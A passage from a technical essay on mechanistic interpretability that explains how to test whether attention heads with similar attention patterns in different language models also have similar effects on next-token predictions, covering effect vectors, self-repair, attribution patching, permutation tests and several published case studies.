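Path patching measures what *Interpretability in the Wild* calls a head's direct effect when the receiver is the final residual stream. This differs slightly from direct logit attribution because it includes routes through MLPs. Anyone comparing direct effects from two papers should check which version each one used. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general formalism for claims about which paths carry a behaviour.

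### The effect vector and the KL divergence

The formulas so far give one number for each token. Collecting them over the whole vocabulary gives a fuller record of what a head does. A head's effect vector on a prompt is the change in log-probability of every token when the head is ablated:

$$e_h(w) = \log p_{-h}(w) - \log p(w)$$

Here $p$ is the model's ordinary output distribution and $p_{-h}$ is the distribution without the head. Entries are negative for tokens the head was promoting. The effect similarity of two heads is the cosine similarity of their effect vectors, averaged over the same prompts.

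Many studies report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is a weighted average of the same entries:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{-h}) = -\sum_w p(w)\, e_h(w)$$

The average is never negative and has lost track of which tokens went up or down. In an invented case, the model is torn between Mary and John, and two heads, C and D, pull in opposite directions:

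| | Mary | John | store | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | – |
| Without C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| Without D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.053 |

Heads C and D have the same KL divergence, but their effect vectors, (−0.41, 0.29, 0) and (0.29, −0.41, 0), are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.94.

Heads that promote different tokens can have very similar effect vectors, because probabilities must sum to one. Head A in the first section raised Mary's logit from 2 to 3. Removing it lowers Mary's log-probability by 0.24 and raises every other token's by 0.76. In a vocabulary of 50,000, its effect vector therefore has 49,999 entries of 0.76 and one of −0.24. A head that promotes only "John" would also have a nearly constant vector, and the cosine similarity between the two would be above 0.99. Subtracting each vector's mean removes the constant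 and lowers the similarity to about zero.

Even after centring, thousands of tokens that are very unlikely to come next can outweigh the few that matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by weighting each token's logit change by its probability $p$ in the ordinary run. It measures the size of an effect as the variance of the logit changes under $p$, which for small effects is about twice the KL divergence. The same weighting works for the cosine similarity between two heads' effects, which can then discount improbable tokens while still comparing direction.

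### Self-repair

Ablating a head may barely change the output even if the head contributes to it, because other heads can compensate. The standard example is the GPT-2 small circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three changes the margin between the two names' logits by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

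Rushing and Nanda quantify this self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Estimates of the size of self-repair vary. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers on factual prompts and found that later layers restored about 70% of the logit lost by removing a layer in the middle of the network. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads in several model families on ordinary text and found self-repair for many later-layer heads. The repair was partial and erratic, and for a single head it ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the original effect on others. They also note anecdotally that previous-token and induction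 heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. If that holds up, ablation is more trustworthy for the heads that researchers most often match between models.

Some of the repair is an artefact of layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the remaining logits grow. With $S$ and $S'$ for the scale before and after, and no later components to respond,

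$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Ahmad and colleagues put normalisation's share at no more than 4.5% of the response they examined. The two figures come from different interventions. Rushing and Nanda replace a whole head's output with an unrelated one, which usually shrinks the residual stream, while Ahmad and colleagues swap one neuron's value between closely matched prompts, which doesn't have to.

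The rest comes from later components, whose role is disputed. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the primary heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues found instead that most of the compensating components already opposed the signal in the ordinary run. Of the 81 directions they tested, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength, and 16 reinforced it. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which makes the components appear to compensate for the loss.

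The distinction changes what an ablation result means. Suppose a head adds 1 to Mary's logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.3, which is the head's net contribution. If a dormant backup instead adds 0.7 after the ablation, the logit also falls by 0.3, but the head was contributing the full 1 in the ordinary run. GPT-2 small seems to have both mechanisms. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the repair in the name circuit to two heads that normally suppress the name, and found that other backup heads used a qualitatively different mechanism.

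Two heads in different models can therefore have the same direct effect but very different total effects, because one model has backups and the other doesn't. If repair is nearly complete, the remaining effect vector may be mostly noise, and a low similarity score would be weak evidence that the heads differ. Reporting the direct effect beside the total effect exposes this problem for late heads. Another check, from Gong and colleagues, is to measure each head's ablation effect before and after removing a known set of primary heads and see which heads' effects grow. On GPT-2 small, this separated the eight backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665.

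### Attribution patching

Patching every component one at a time takes a separate run for each. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate from the gradient. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity of interest, such as a logit difference, the estimated effect of patching a component $n$ is

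$$\hat I(n) = \left(n(x_{\text{noise}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\right)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

with the gradient taken on the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover every component at once.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, and Kramár and colleagues found two ways this can make important components look unimportant. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to its queries or keys have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full patch would redirect its attention. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can bring the estimate close to zero. Their corrected version recomputes the attention weights exactly and repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient blocked at a time.

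*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) checked the approximation against full patching of single heads in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The model had to complete abstract sequences, such as AAABAAA with B, and the measure was the probability of the right answer. The approximate and fully patched effects correlated at 0.983 by value (Pearson) but only 0.60 by rank (Spearman). The lists of the top 20, 50 and 150 heads overlapped by 95%, 90% and 91%.

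These numbers would be consistent if a few heads have large effects and the rest have almost none. The large effects would mostly determine the Pearson correlation, while the thousands of near-zero effects, whose order changes easily, would mostly determine the Spearman. So attribution patching is a good way to find the most important heads in this model on this task, but a poor way to rank the others. A study that pairs heads by attention pattern will include many of those other heads.

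Estimating effects with gradients also saves less computation when the goal is an effect vector, which has one number per vocabulary token. One backward pass estimates every head's effect on just one of those numbers. Ablating a single head takes one forward pass and gives the exact change in all of them, so covering every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 forward passes per prompt.

### Comparing effects across vocabularies

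Effect vectors from models with different vocabularies have different lengths, and their entries refer to different strings. The simplest solution is to keep only words that are a single token in both models, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues did for attention. Ahmad and colleagues and Pinier and colleagues apply a similar filter to their test words, one tokenizer at a time. Ahmad and colleagues also average the logits of variants such as "true", "True" and "TRUE", so that models that keep different numbers of variants stay on a comparable scale.

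After this filtering, a researcher can subtract each vector's mean over the shared words and compute the cosine similarity as before. The result is the same for logits and log-probabilities, which differ only by a constant, and tokens outside the shared list no longer affect it.

Filtering out tokens that are not in both vocabularies can also hide similarities between heads. If Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B each have a head that promotes "Wednesday", but only Mistral-7B has a single token for the word, the filter discards the evidence that the heads match. Treating Llama-2-7B's first piece, "Wed", as equivalent to "Wednesday" would be wrong in other contexts, because "Wedding" may start with the same piece. Multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces is more accurate, but it takes extra runs and measures the head at several positions in one model and only one in the other.

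The filter can also hide a difference. If a head shifts probability from all the shared words equally to tokens outside the list, its centred vector is zero, however large the shift. Reporting how much of each model's probability falls on the shared words helps show how much the comparison could miss. At 90%, the comparison covers most of what the heads could change, but at 40%, two heads could score as nearly identical while having different effects on most of the likely next tokens.

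## Testing attention similarity and effect similarity together

For any pair of heads from two different models, a researcher can compute an attention similarity and an effect similarity. The joint test measures how well the first predicts the second. If attention similarity is a good predictor, a head in Mistral-7B that attends like a well-studied head in Llama-2-7B probably changes the next-token prediction in a similar way. Otherwise, the researcher has to ablate the Mistral head to learn its effect.

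### The procedure

1. Choose two models that split text the same way, and two sets of prompts with no text in common.
2. Run both models on the first set. For every head $h$ in the first model and every head $h'$ in the second, compute the cosine similarity of their attention patterns on each prompt. Average over the prompts to get $S(h,h')$.
3. Run both models on the second set, first intact and then with one head ablated at a time. Record each head's effect vector and subtract its mean.
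4. For every cross-model pair, compute the cosine similarity of the two effect vectors on each prompt. Average again to get $E(h,h')$.
5. Check whether $E$ tends to be high where $S$ is high.

Two models the size of GPT-2 small have 144 heads each, which gives 144 × 144 = 20,736 pairs of heads to compare. With 100 prompts in the second set, ablating each head separately takes 288 × 100 = 28,800 runs.

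The most direct way to do step 5 is a rank correlation between $S$ and $E$ over all the pairs. The usual significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations. These pairs are far from independent, because only 288 heads supply all 20,736 of them, and one unusual head affects 144 pairs. A permutation test gets around this. The researcher shuffles the second model's head labels in $E$, leaves $S$ alone, and recomputes the correlation. After $B$ shuffles, with $\rho$ the real correlation and $\rho_b$ the one from shuffle $b$,

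$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \rho_b \ge \rho\}}{1 + B}$$

With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001.

In most of the 20,736 pairs, the two heads are unrelated, so the correlation mainly reflects differences between unlike heads. It could be fairly high just because attention patterns separate sink heads from all the others, or weak even if every head's closest match by attention has the same effect.

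A second approach is to cluster the heads of both models together, using attention alone, and compare effect similarity inside and between clusters:

$$\Delta = \bar{E}_{\text{same cluster}} - \bar{E}_{\text{different clusters}}$$

Both averages include only cross-model pairs, and shuffling the cluster labels of the second model's heads gives a p-value. Comparing clusters suits models that divide a job differently, for example when three heads in one model do the work of a single head in the other. The clustering must not use output measurements, because they would almost guarantee a positive $\Delta$.

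The strictest approach counts how often a head's closest match by attention is also its closest match by effect. A random guess would be right 1 time in 144 in GPT-2 small, or 1 time in 12 if the search covers one layer. This count can be too strict, because if the second model has four nearly identical previous-token heads, tiny differences decide which of them ranks first on each measure. Reporting the attention match's rank on effect similarity reduces this problem, since second out of 144 is still a good result.

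### A small invented example

Two models have four heads each. Matching the heads by attention similarity pairs K with K′, L with L′, M with M′ and N with N′. The table shows the effect similarity of every cross-model pair, with the attention matches in bold.

| | K′ | L′ | M′ | N′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| L | −0.1 | **−0.7** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| M | 0.2 | 0.0 | **0.1** | −0.1 |
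| N | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | **0.6** |

The matched pairs have a mean effect similarity of (0.8 − 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.2, against 0.05 for all 16 pairs. The four values vary so widely that the mean describes none of them well. K and N each match a head with similar attention and similar effects. L and L′ attend alike but push the prediction in nearly opposite directions. M is inert, meaning that removing it hardly changes the output, so its effect vector is mostly noise and resembles nothing in the other model.

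There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the heads. Four of them, including the pairing by attention, have a mean effect similarity of 0.2 or more, so the p-value is 4/24, or about 0.17. If L and L′ had an effect similarity of 0.7 instead of −0.7, the mean would be 0.55 and no other pairing would reach it. The p-value would then be 1/24, or about 0.04, the smallest possible with four heads. Leaving out the inert head raises the mean slightly, to 0.23, but leaves only six pairings, so the smallest possible p-value becomes 1/6.

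K and N succeed on the nearest-head count, but L is closest in effect to N′, and M to K′. Two successes out of four is more than the one expected from guessing, but eight of the 24 pairings also give two.

### Controls

A positive result may have an uninteresting explanation, most likely depth, because both similarities depend on it. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* shows roughly how much unrelated models share on depth alone. For each of 67 models, it measures each head's share of the total attention, weighting attention by the size of what the head writes, and adds up these shares in ten bins of relative depth. Profiles from the same model on two halves of the documents had a rank correlation of 0.99. Profiles from models with different architectures still had a correlation of 0.37, without matching individual heads. Shuffling heads only among others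 at the same relative depth controls for this, because depth is then equally matched in the real and the shuffled data.

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For one row of the pattern it is

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log i}\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

which is 0 when all the weight falls on one position and 1 when the head attends evenly to all $i$ available positions. Two heads that attend to everything evenly have nearly identical patterns. What they write is an average over the whole text, so their effects may also be bland and alike. Such pairs can produce a correlation between $S$ and $E$ that has nothing to do with shared specialised behaviour. Shuffling only among heads of similar entropy removes them as an explanation. This costs less statistical power than one might fear. If a layer's 12 heads fall into three entropy groups of four, there are still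 24³ = 13,824 ways to shuffle that layer.

Heads with almost no effect cause the opposite problem, since their noisy effect vectors pull $E$ towards zero and can hide a real relationship. Researchers can identify them by computing each head's effect vector twice on the same prompts, using different donor prompts for the ablation. If the two vectors aren't similar, no head in another model can be expected to match either. Their similarity also gives a ceiling for cross-model scores, so if it is only 0.6, a cross-model score of 0.5 is very good. Researchers should fix the cutoff before looking at $E$ and report how many heads it removes, because a strong result on 30 of 144 heads applies only to those 30. Some heads will look inert only because backup heads make up for their loss, so it helps to check the direct effect before discarding them.

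The effect step uses new prompts because the best match among 144 candidates is partly a product of chance. That head was chosen partly because it happened to attend to the same tokens on the original prompts. If both heads copy whatever they attend to, they will also promote the same tokens on those prompts, and their effect similarity will be high. On new text, they might attend to different tokens and promote different ones, so measuring the effect there tests whether the match carries over.

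Some studies compare a chosen set of heads with a random set that has the same number of heads in each layer. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows why one random draw may not be enough. It repeated this kind of control with eight more draws on each of its models of about a billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, a large effect from removing random heads depended mostly on which heads were drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws whenever a control's effect is large or has an unexpected sign.

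### Whole models and families of heads

There is already evidence that attention and output are related at the level of whole models. *Emergent Structure* sums the attention each token receives from all of a model's heads and compares it with the token's influence on the output, measured with the Jacobian (the derivatives of the output logits with respect to the input vectors). In Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention and influence had an average rank correlation of 0.635 over 85 documents, but only 0.022 when they were taken from different documents. Among models with the same tokenizer, those with more similar next-token predictions also had more similar attention over the tokens.

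This is weak evidence about individual heads, though. The researchers computed the same influence measure for Mamba and RWKV-4, two kinds of language model with no attention heads. It agreed with the attention of transformers about as well as a transformer's own influence measure did, so this kind of agreement can arise without matching heads. The permutation test avoids this problem because every shuffle keeps the same two models and prompts and changes only how the heads are paired.

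Pinier and colleagues come closest to a head-level test in language models. They took the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B whose outputs best matched human brain recordings on their sequence-completion task, and clustered them by how they spread attention over the seven visible symbols. "Repetition" heads attended to repeated symbols, and "novelty" heads to the symbol that appeared only once. They averaged each cluster into a template and scored every head in 17 models by the correlation between its attention profile and the template. They first subtracted each position's average, so that a general tendency to attend to, say, the last symbol did not count.

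They then removed heads in order of score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. On average over the 17 models, removing repetition heads reduced accuracy by up to 11.2 percentage points more than removing random heads. Removing novelty heads never reduced it by more than 0.3 points beyond the random baseline, and usually reduced it less than removing random heads did. So a head's resemblance to an attention template from one model partly predicted its effect in other models.

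It predicted the amount of damage, which leaves open whether the heads promote the same tokens. Most of the 17 models are variants of Llama and Qwen, including base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, so they are far from 17 independent tests. The random sets matched the number of heads but not their layers.

Depth appears to matter a lot. In a follow-up on Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found that removing the 130 heads most like the repetition template lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers lowered it by 15 points, the reverse of the main result. The match was imperfect because some layers had too few novelty heads, so 103 of the 130 came from a nearby layer, typically three layers away. The follow-up also covered only one model. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any joint test that ignores depth.

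Two other studies combine attention and effect without pairing heads across models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) scores heads in Llama, OLMo-2 and Pythia models on how closely their attention matches that of an induction head and on how much they cause copying. The two scores were correlated, both for heads that copy single tokens and for heads that copy whole concepts. This suggests that attention can help identify heads of a known type, in this case induction heads, but two heads that both score highly could still differ in what they copy and when.

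*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) deliberately avoids pairing heads across models. Within each model, it uses activation patching to select the 20 heads that matter most for subject-verb agreement in each language. It then tests whether the heads that two languages share also distribute their attention over the same roles in the sentence. It compares only the resulting similarity scores between models. The method therefore can't show which head in one model corresponds to which in another, but it also avoids the errors that a matching step could introduce.

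### Clustering heads in two protein models

*Induction Meets Biology* examined attention and output together in two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, as they predicted a hidden amino acid in a protein where part of the sequence repeats elsewhere. It first identified the components that matter for this task, including 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 heads and 102 of ESM-C's 648. It then described each of these heads with nine features and grouped them separately for each model using k-means clustering, which sorts items into a fixed number of groups around their averages.

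Six of the features depend only on attention, including attention entropy and how much a head's attention changes when the researchers disrupt the repeat. Two depend on the head's output. One is the size of that output relative to everything its layer's attention adds, and the other is vocabulary entropy, which is low when the head's direct effect favours only a few amino acids. The ninth feature, the induction score, averages an attention measure (how strongly the head attends between matching positions in the two repeats) and an output measure (how strongly it promotes the token it attends to most).

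In both models, three groups emerged: heads that attend at a fixed distance, heads that favour particular amino acids, and induction heads. The table shows the group averages, with ESM-3 first and ESM-C second.

| | Fixed distance | Induction | Amino-acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 99, 62 | 7, 12 | 43, 28 |
| Attention entropy | 0.32, 0.31 | 0.54, 0.50 | 0.77, 0.71 |
| Change in attention when the repeat is disrupted | 0.08, 0.09 | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.28, 0.29 |
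| Size of output relative to the layer's | 0.29, 0.30 | 0.46, 0.32 | 0.19, 0.22 |
| Vocabulary entropy | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.45 | 0.56, 0.65 |

The induction heads of the two models respond to a disrupted repeat almost identically, but their outputs are less alike. In ESM-3 they write more relative to their layer and concentrate their effect on far fewer amino acids. Other attention features did not all agree as closely as the two in the table, and one or two unusual heads can easily shift averages over 7 and 12 heads. The comparison still suggests how attention could match well between models while the strength and focus of the effect did not. In both models, the induction heads were the first group to raise the probability of the correct amino acid, in the middle layers, so the broad direction of the effect was the same at the group level.

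The study does not test attention similarity and effect similarity together, and its clusters can't replace such a test. K-means grouped the heads by both attention and output features, so heads in the same cluster have similar outputs partly by construction. A statistical check found significant differences between the clusters on every feature, but this was almost guaranteed because k-means had chosen the clusters to differ on those features. The data would support a proper test, in which one could cluster heads on only the six attention features, then compare the effect vectors of ESM-3 and ESM-C heads in matching clusters. The outputs of these two models would be easier to compare than those of most language models because both work with amino acids.

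### Clusters by training trajectory

Earlier work compared separately trained models through the way their heads develop. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. For each head, they estimated how precisely training had to set its weights:

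$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_w[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the model's average loss on $n$ text samples and $w^*$ is the trained weights. The expectation is over random changes to that one head's weights, sampled near $w^*$ with a preference for low loss. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this preference. If many nearby settings work as well as the trained one, the loss barely rises and the score is low. A head that has memorised many specific word sequences needs more exact weights and gets a higher score.

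Wang and colleagues computed this score for each head throughout training and clustered the resulting curves by k-means. The clusters corresponded to types of head that they had identified separately. Previous-token and current-token heads were identifiable by their attention, and two others were induction heads. The rest were "multigram" heads, whose removal mainly hurt the prediction of common token sequences.

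Wang and colleagues then trained the same architecture from three other random seeds and applied the clusters from the first run. The clusters carried over well, though two of the four runs had two induction heads and two previous-token heads, while the other two had one of each. In one run a previous-token head was wrongly placed in the current-token cluster, and in another the current-token head did not stand out from the rest. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye because the standard measures of cluster quality did not help with only eight curves per layer.

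These results support a link between a head's type and how it develops across independently trained models. But the score measures how sensitive the loss is to a head's weights, not which tokens the head makes more likely, so two heads with matching curves could still have opposite effects.

The choice of text also matters. In the first run, the two induction heads finished training with nearly identical scores on general text, but one scored clearly higher on computer code. Ablations showed that this head contributed more to repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters. A joint test that used only ordinary prose could rate two such heads as more alike than they are.

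### The missing large-scale test

A limited literature search in December 2026 found no published study that runs the full joint test on independently trained language models at scale, though it may have missed one. *Emergent Structure* cites Xu (2026) and Paulo and Belrose (2026) for the claim that specific heads are generally not identifiable across models. If that is right, the nearest-head count would probably be low. Effect similarity could still be higher within attention clusters than between them if models develop the same kinds of head without a one-to-one match.

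Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. Bali and colleagues already have the hardest part to obtain, a large set of independently trained models with heads matched by attention. To finish the test on one of their GPT-2 small versions, they would need to ablate each of the 144 heads in all five runs and record the effect vectors. On 100 new prompts, that would take 72,000 forward passes through a model of 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the five runs.

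## Where attention and effect come apart inside one model

Several research teams have compared where heads attend with what they write to the residual stream in a single model, where all heads share that stream and one vocabulary. Their results limit what similar attention patterns can prove about heads in different models. If two heads in the same model can attend to the same word but have opposite effects on the output, a head in another model that attends to that word could have either effect. If heads with different attention patterns can write in the same way, searching for counterparts by attention pattern will miss some of them.

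### Two heads that attend to the same name

The best-studied example of heads with similar attention but different effects is in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "John and Mary went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) describes the name movers, which attend from the last position to earlier names and copy "Mary" to the output. Head 7 of layer 10 (L10H7) also attends to the name from the last position, but it lowers that name's logit. Earlier researchers called it a negative name mover because it seemed to work against the right answer.

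*Copy Suppression* explains this behaviour by looking at ordinary text, where the head is usually helpful. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that a word from the text is about to recur. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

In the sentence about John and Mary, the name movers supply the prediction in step 1 by promoting "Mary". That promotion causes L10H7 to attend to "Mary" and suppress it, which is why the two kinds of head have similar attention patterns but opposite effects on the output.

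The evidence for step 3 comes first from the weights. Suppose L10H7 puts all its attention on a single token. The logits it then adds, ignoring layer normalisation, are one column of the matrix

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $W_E$ holds the token embeddings. The first layer's MLP is included because, in GPT-2 small, its output serves as a better description of a token than the raw embedding. Each column belongs to one attended token and lists the change in every logit. The entry on the diagonal is the change in the attended token's own logit, so a head that copies has large positive entries there. For L10H7, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of GPT-2 small's vocabulary, and in the bottom 5% for 98.86%.

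Positions in real text hold more information than a single token, so the researchers also tested L10H7 on text from an open replication of GPT-2's training data. In 78.24% of the cases where the head attended strongly to an earlier token, that token was among the ten whose logits the head's direct effect lowered most. Strong attention therefore usually, but not always, goes with strong suppression.

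To see how much of the head this accounts for, they stripped away everything else it does. The reduced head could only lower the logit of a token it attended to, and only if that token was among the 5% of source tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point. They then compared the damage with that from mean-ablating the head's direct effect:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{reduced}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

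Each $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it reads gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained behaviour is in what the head writes.

On prompts like the one about John and Mary, a study that matched heads by their attention at the last position could easily pair a name mover with a copy-suppression head. More varied prompts might separate them, because L10H7 attends to any word that the earlier layers are about to repeat, not just names.

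A head's pattern can also depend on which other components are running. Nainani and colleagues tested prompts that repeat both names by adding a remark that Mary was happy. When they ran the name circuit alone, with the rest of the model mean-ablated, most heads attended almost exactly as they had on the original prompts. In the full model, the attention of several heads changed more, especially that of the name movers. Attention in the isolated circuit was stable partly because the ablation had cut off information about the other repeated name. Anyone who compares a head in an isolated circuit with a head in a complete model may therefore be comparing heads under different conditions.

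### Previous-token heads that share a mechanism

Attention to the preceding token is so simple that heads in any two models can share it. Bushnaq and colleagues studied what such heads write in one layer of their four-layer model, which has 67 million parameters. They split the layer's weight matrices into simple pieces and found one query piece and one key piece that together produce attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the interaction between these two pieces destroyed that attention in every head where it was moderate or strong, so the heads share the mechanism that produces the pattern as well.

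The researchers then asked whether the heads also move the same information. Each head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the residual stream. The researchers measured how much these subspaces overlap between heads, giving more weight to directions in which the model's activations vary, and compared the result with random matrices. The overlap was about the same as for random matrices, or slightly lower for the subspaces the heads read from and slightly higher for those they write to.

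This evidence is weak, and Bushnaq and colleagues say only that it "weakly suggests" that previous-token behaviour spans distinct subspaces. It covers one layer of one small model. The strongest previous-token head puts only about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, so the heads' patterns are not identical. Different subspaces also don't guarantee different effects on the output, since later layers could turn two different vectors into the same change in the logits. Ablating each head and recording its effect vector would be a more direct test. Still, if heads with similar patterns usually wrote similar outputs, one would expect their subspaces to overlap well above the random level.

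### Ranking heads by attention and by output

Anyone matching thousands of heads mainly needs to know how often attention and effect disagree. Two studies give a rough idea by ranking the same heads by attention and by effect.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, studied heads that find the relevant passage in a long text. Their questions require some inference, so the answer can differ from the words a head needs to read. In their example, the head needs to read "Eiffel Tower", but the answer is "Yuki". They scored each head by how much more it directly raised the answer's logit by reading the relevant passage than by reading an average stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. As a control, they repeated the procedure using the attention weight on each position instead of that position's contribution to the logit.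 They then disabled the top heads from each ranking and scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct ones.

The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401. Disabling the top 50 heads by written contribution reduced the score to 0.000, while disabling the top 50 by attention reduced it to 0.148. On Qwen3-32B, the corresponding scores were 0.077 and 0.346. Disabling heads chosen by written contribution also did more damage in Gemma-3-12B, and the two methods were comparable in two other models. The result reversed in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads chosen by attention reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for 20 heads chosen by written contribution.

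Attention was therefore a useful guide, but it was more reliable in some models than in others. The reversal also shows that a score based on output can fail. The score used here counts only a head's direct effect, so it can miss a head that affects the output through later layers. Gema and colleagues investigate this as a possible cause of the Gemma result.

*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares where heads attend with what they output in four vision-language models, each with 1,152 heads. The researchers showed a model several images and a question about one of them, then ranked the heads in two ways. "Pointer" heads put the most attention on the right image, while "writer" heads produce outputs from which a small trained network can identify that image among 1,200 candidates.

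Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointers were also among the top 100 writers. Two random lists of 100 from the 1,152 heads would share about 9 (100 × 100 / 1,152 ≈ 8.7). So heads that attend to the right image are much more likely to carry information about it, but more than half of the top pointers were not top writers.

Park and colleagues then set the outputs of selected heads to zero during the question and measured the drop in accuracy on another benchmark. Removing heads on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that were only pointers had a modest and less consistent effect, and removing those that were only writers was hard to tell apart from removing random heads.

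The cutoff of 100 exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because a head ranked 101st counts as a miss. Heads on both lists may also be stronger pointers than the rest, which could explain part of their larger effect. A writer head's output only has to contain information that a trained network can extract, whether or not the model uses that information. The failure of the writer-only heads suggests the model often doesn't use it.

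### Control heads matched on attention

A more controlled approach is to intervene both on the heads that seem to do a job and on other heads with the same attention behaviour. Zhang (2026) did this in *Seen but Unsaid* for vision-language models that had to match a marked point in one image to one of four candidates in another. These models encode the images separately, so the comparison depends on heads through which tokens of the second image attend to the first. Zhang identified 32 such heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B.

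Zhang matched each of these comparison heads with a control head that sent a similar total amount of attention from the second image to the first, excluding the heads that best located the corresponding region, and made three such control sets for each model. Zhang then spread each head's attention to the first image evenly over that image, keeping the total the same. In Qwen3-VL-8B, doing this to the comparison heads lowered accuracy on matching copied shapes by 17.2 percentage points, while doing it to a control set lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. In InternVL3.5-8B, the drops were 20.2 points for the comparison heads and at most 6.6 points for a control set.

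In a second experiment, Zhang trained only the selected heads on the harder task of matching corresponding parts of different objects of the same kind. Zhang trained either the heads' query and key weights or their query weights alone. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy after this training. Without this training, they scored 43.0 and 35.4 per cent.

| Heads trained | Qwen, queries and keys | Qwen, queries only | InternVL, queries and keys | InternVL, queries only |
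|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison heads | 71.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 58.1 |
| Matched on attention | 67.9 | 65.2 | 58.0 | 53.7 |
| Random, same layers | 67.7 | 63.8 | 58.4 | 53.5 |

In three of the four columns, the matched heads did about as well as random ones. In the fourth, Qwen with only the queries trained, they closed about 40% of the gap between random and comparison heads. The comparison heads came out ahead in every column, but by only 2 to 5 points, and training random heads gave most of the improvement. The groups differ more clearly in the experiment with redistributed attention.

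Zhang matched the heads on how much they attend to the first image, which is much looser than matching their full attention patterns. A head that puts 0.3 of its attention on the marked point would match one that puts 0.3 on an empty corner. The study therefore shows that the amount of attention between images is a poor guide to how useful a head is for comparing them. Zhang concludes that the difference lies in what the heads attend to, so controls with the same full pattern might have done better.

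### Different attention, same copying

The opposite case also occurs. Using its visualisation tool HeadVis, Anthropic examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps with rhyme. When a line of verse ends in "gleam", the head attends from that word to the line break after "dream" in an earlier line. An ordinary induction head would attend to that line break only if the earlier line also ended in "gleam".

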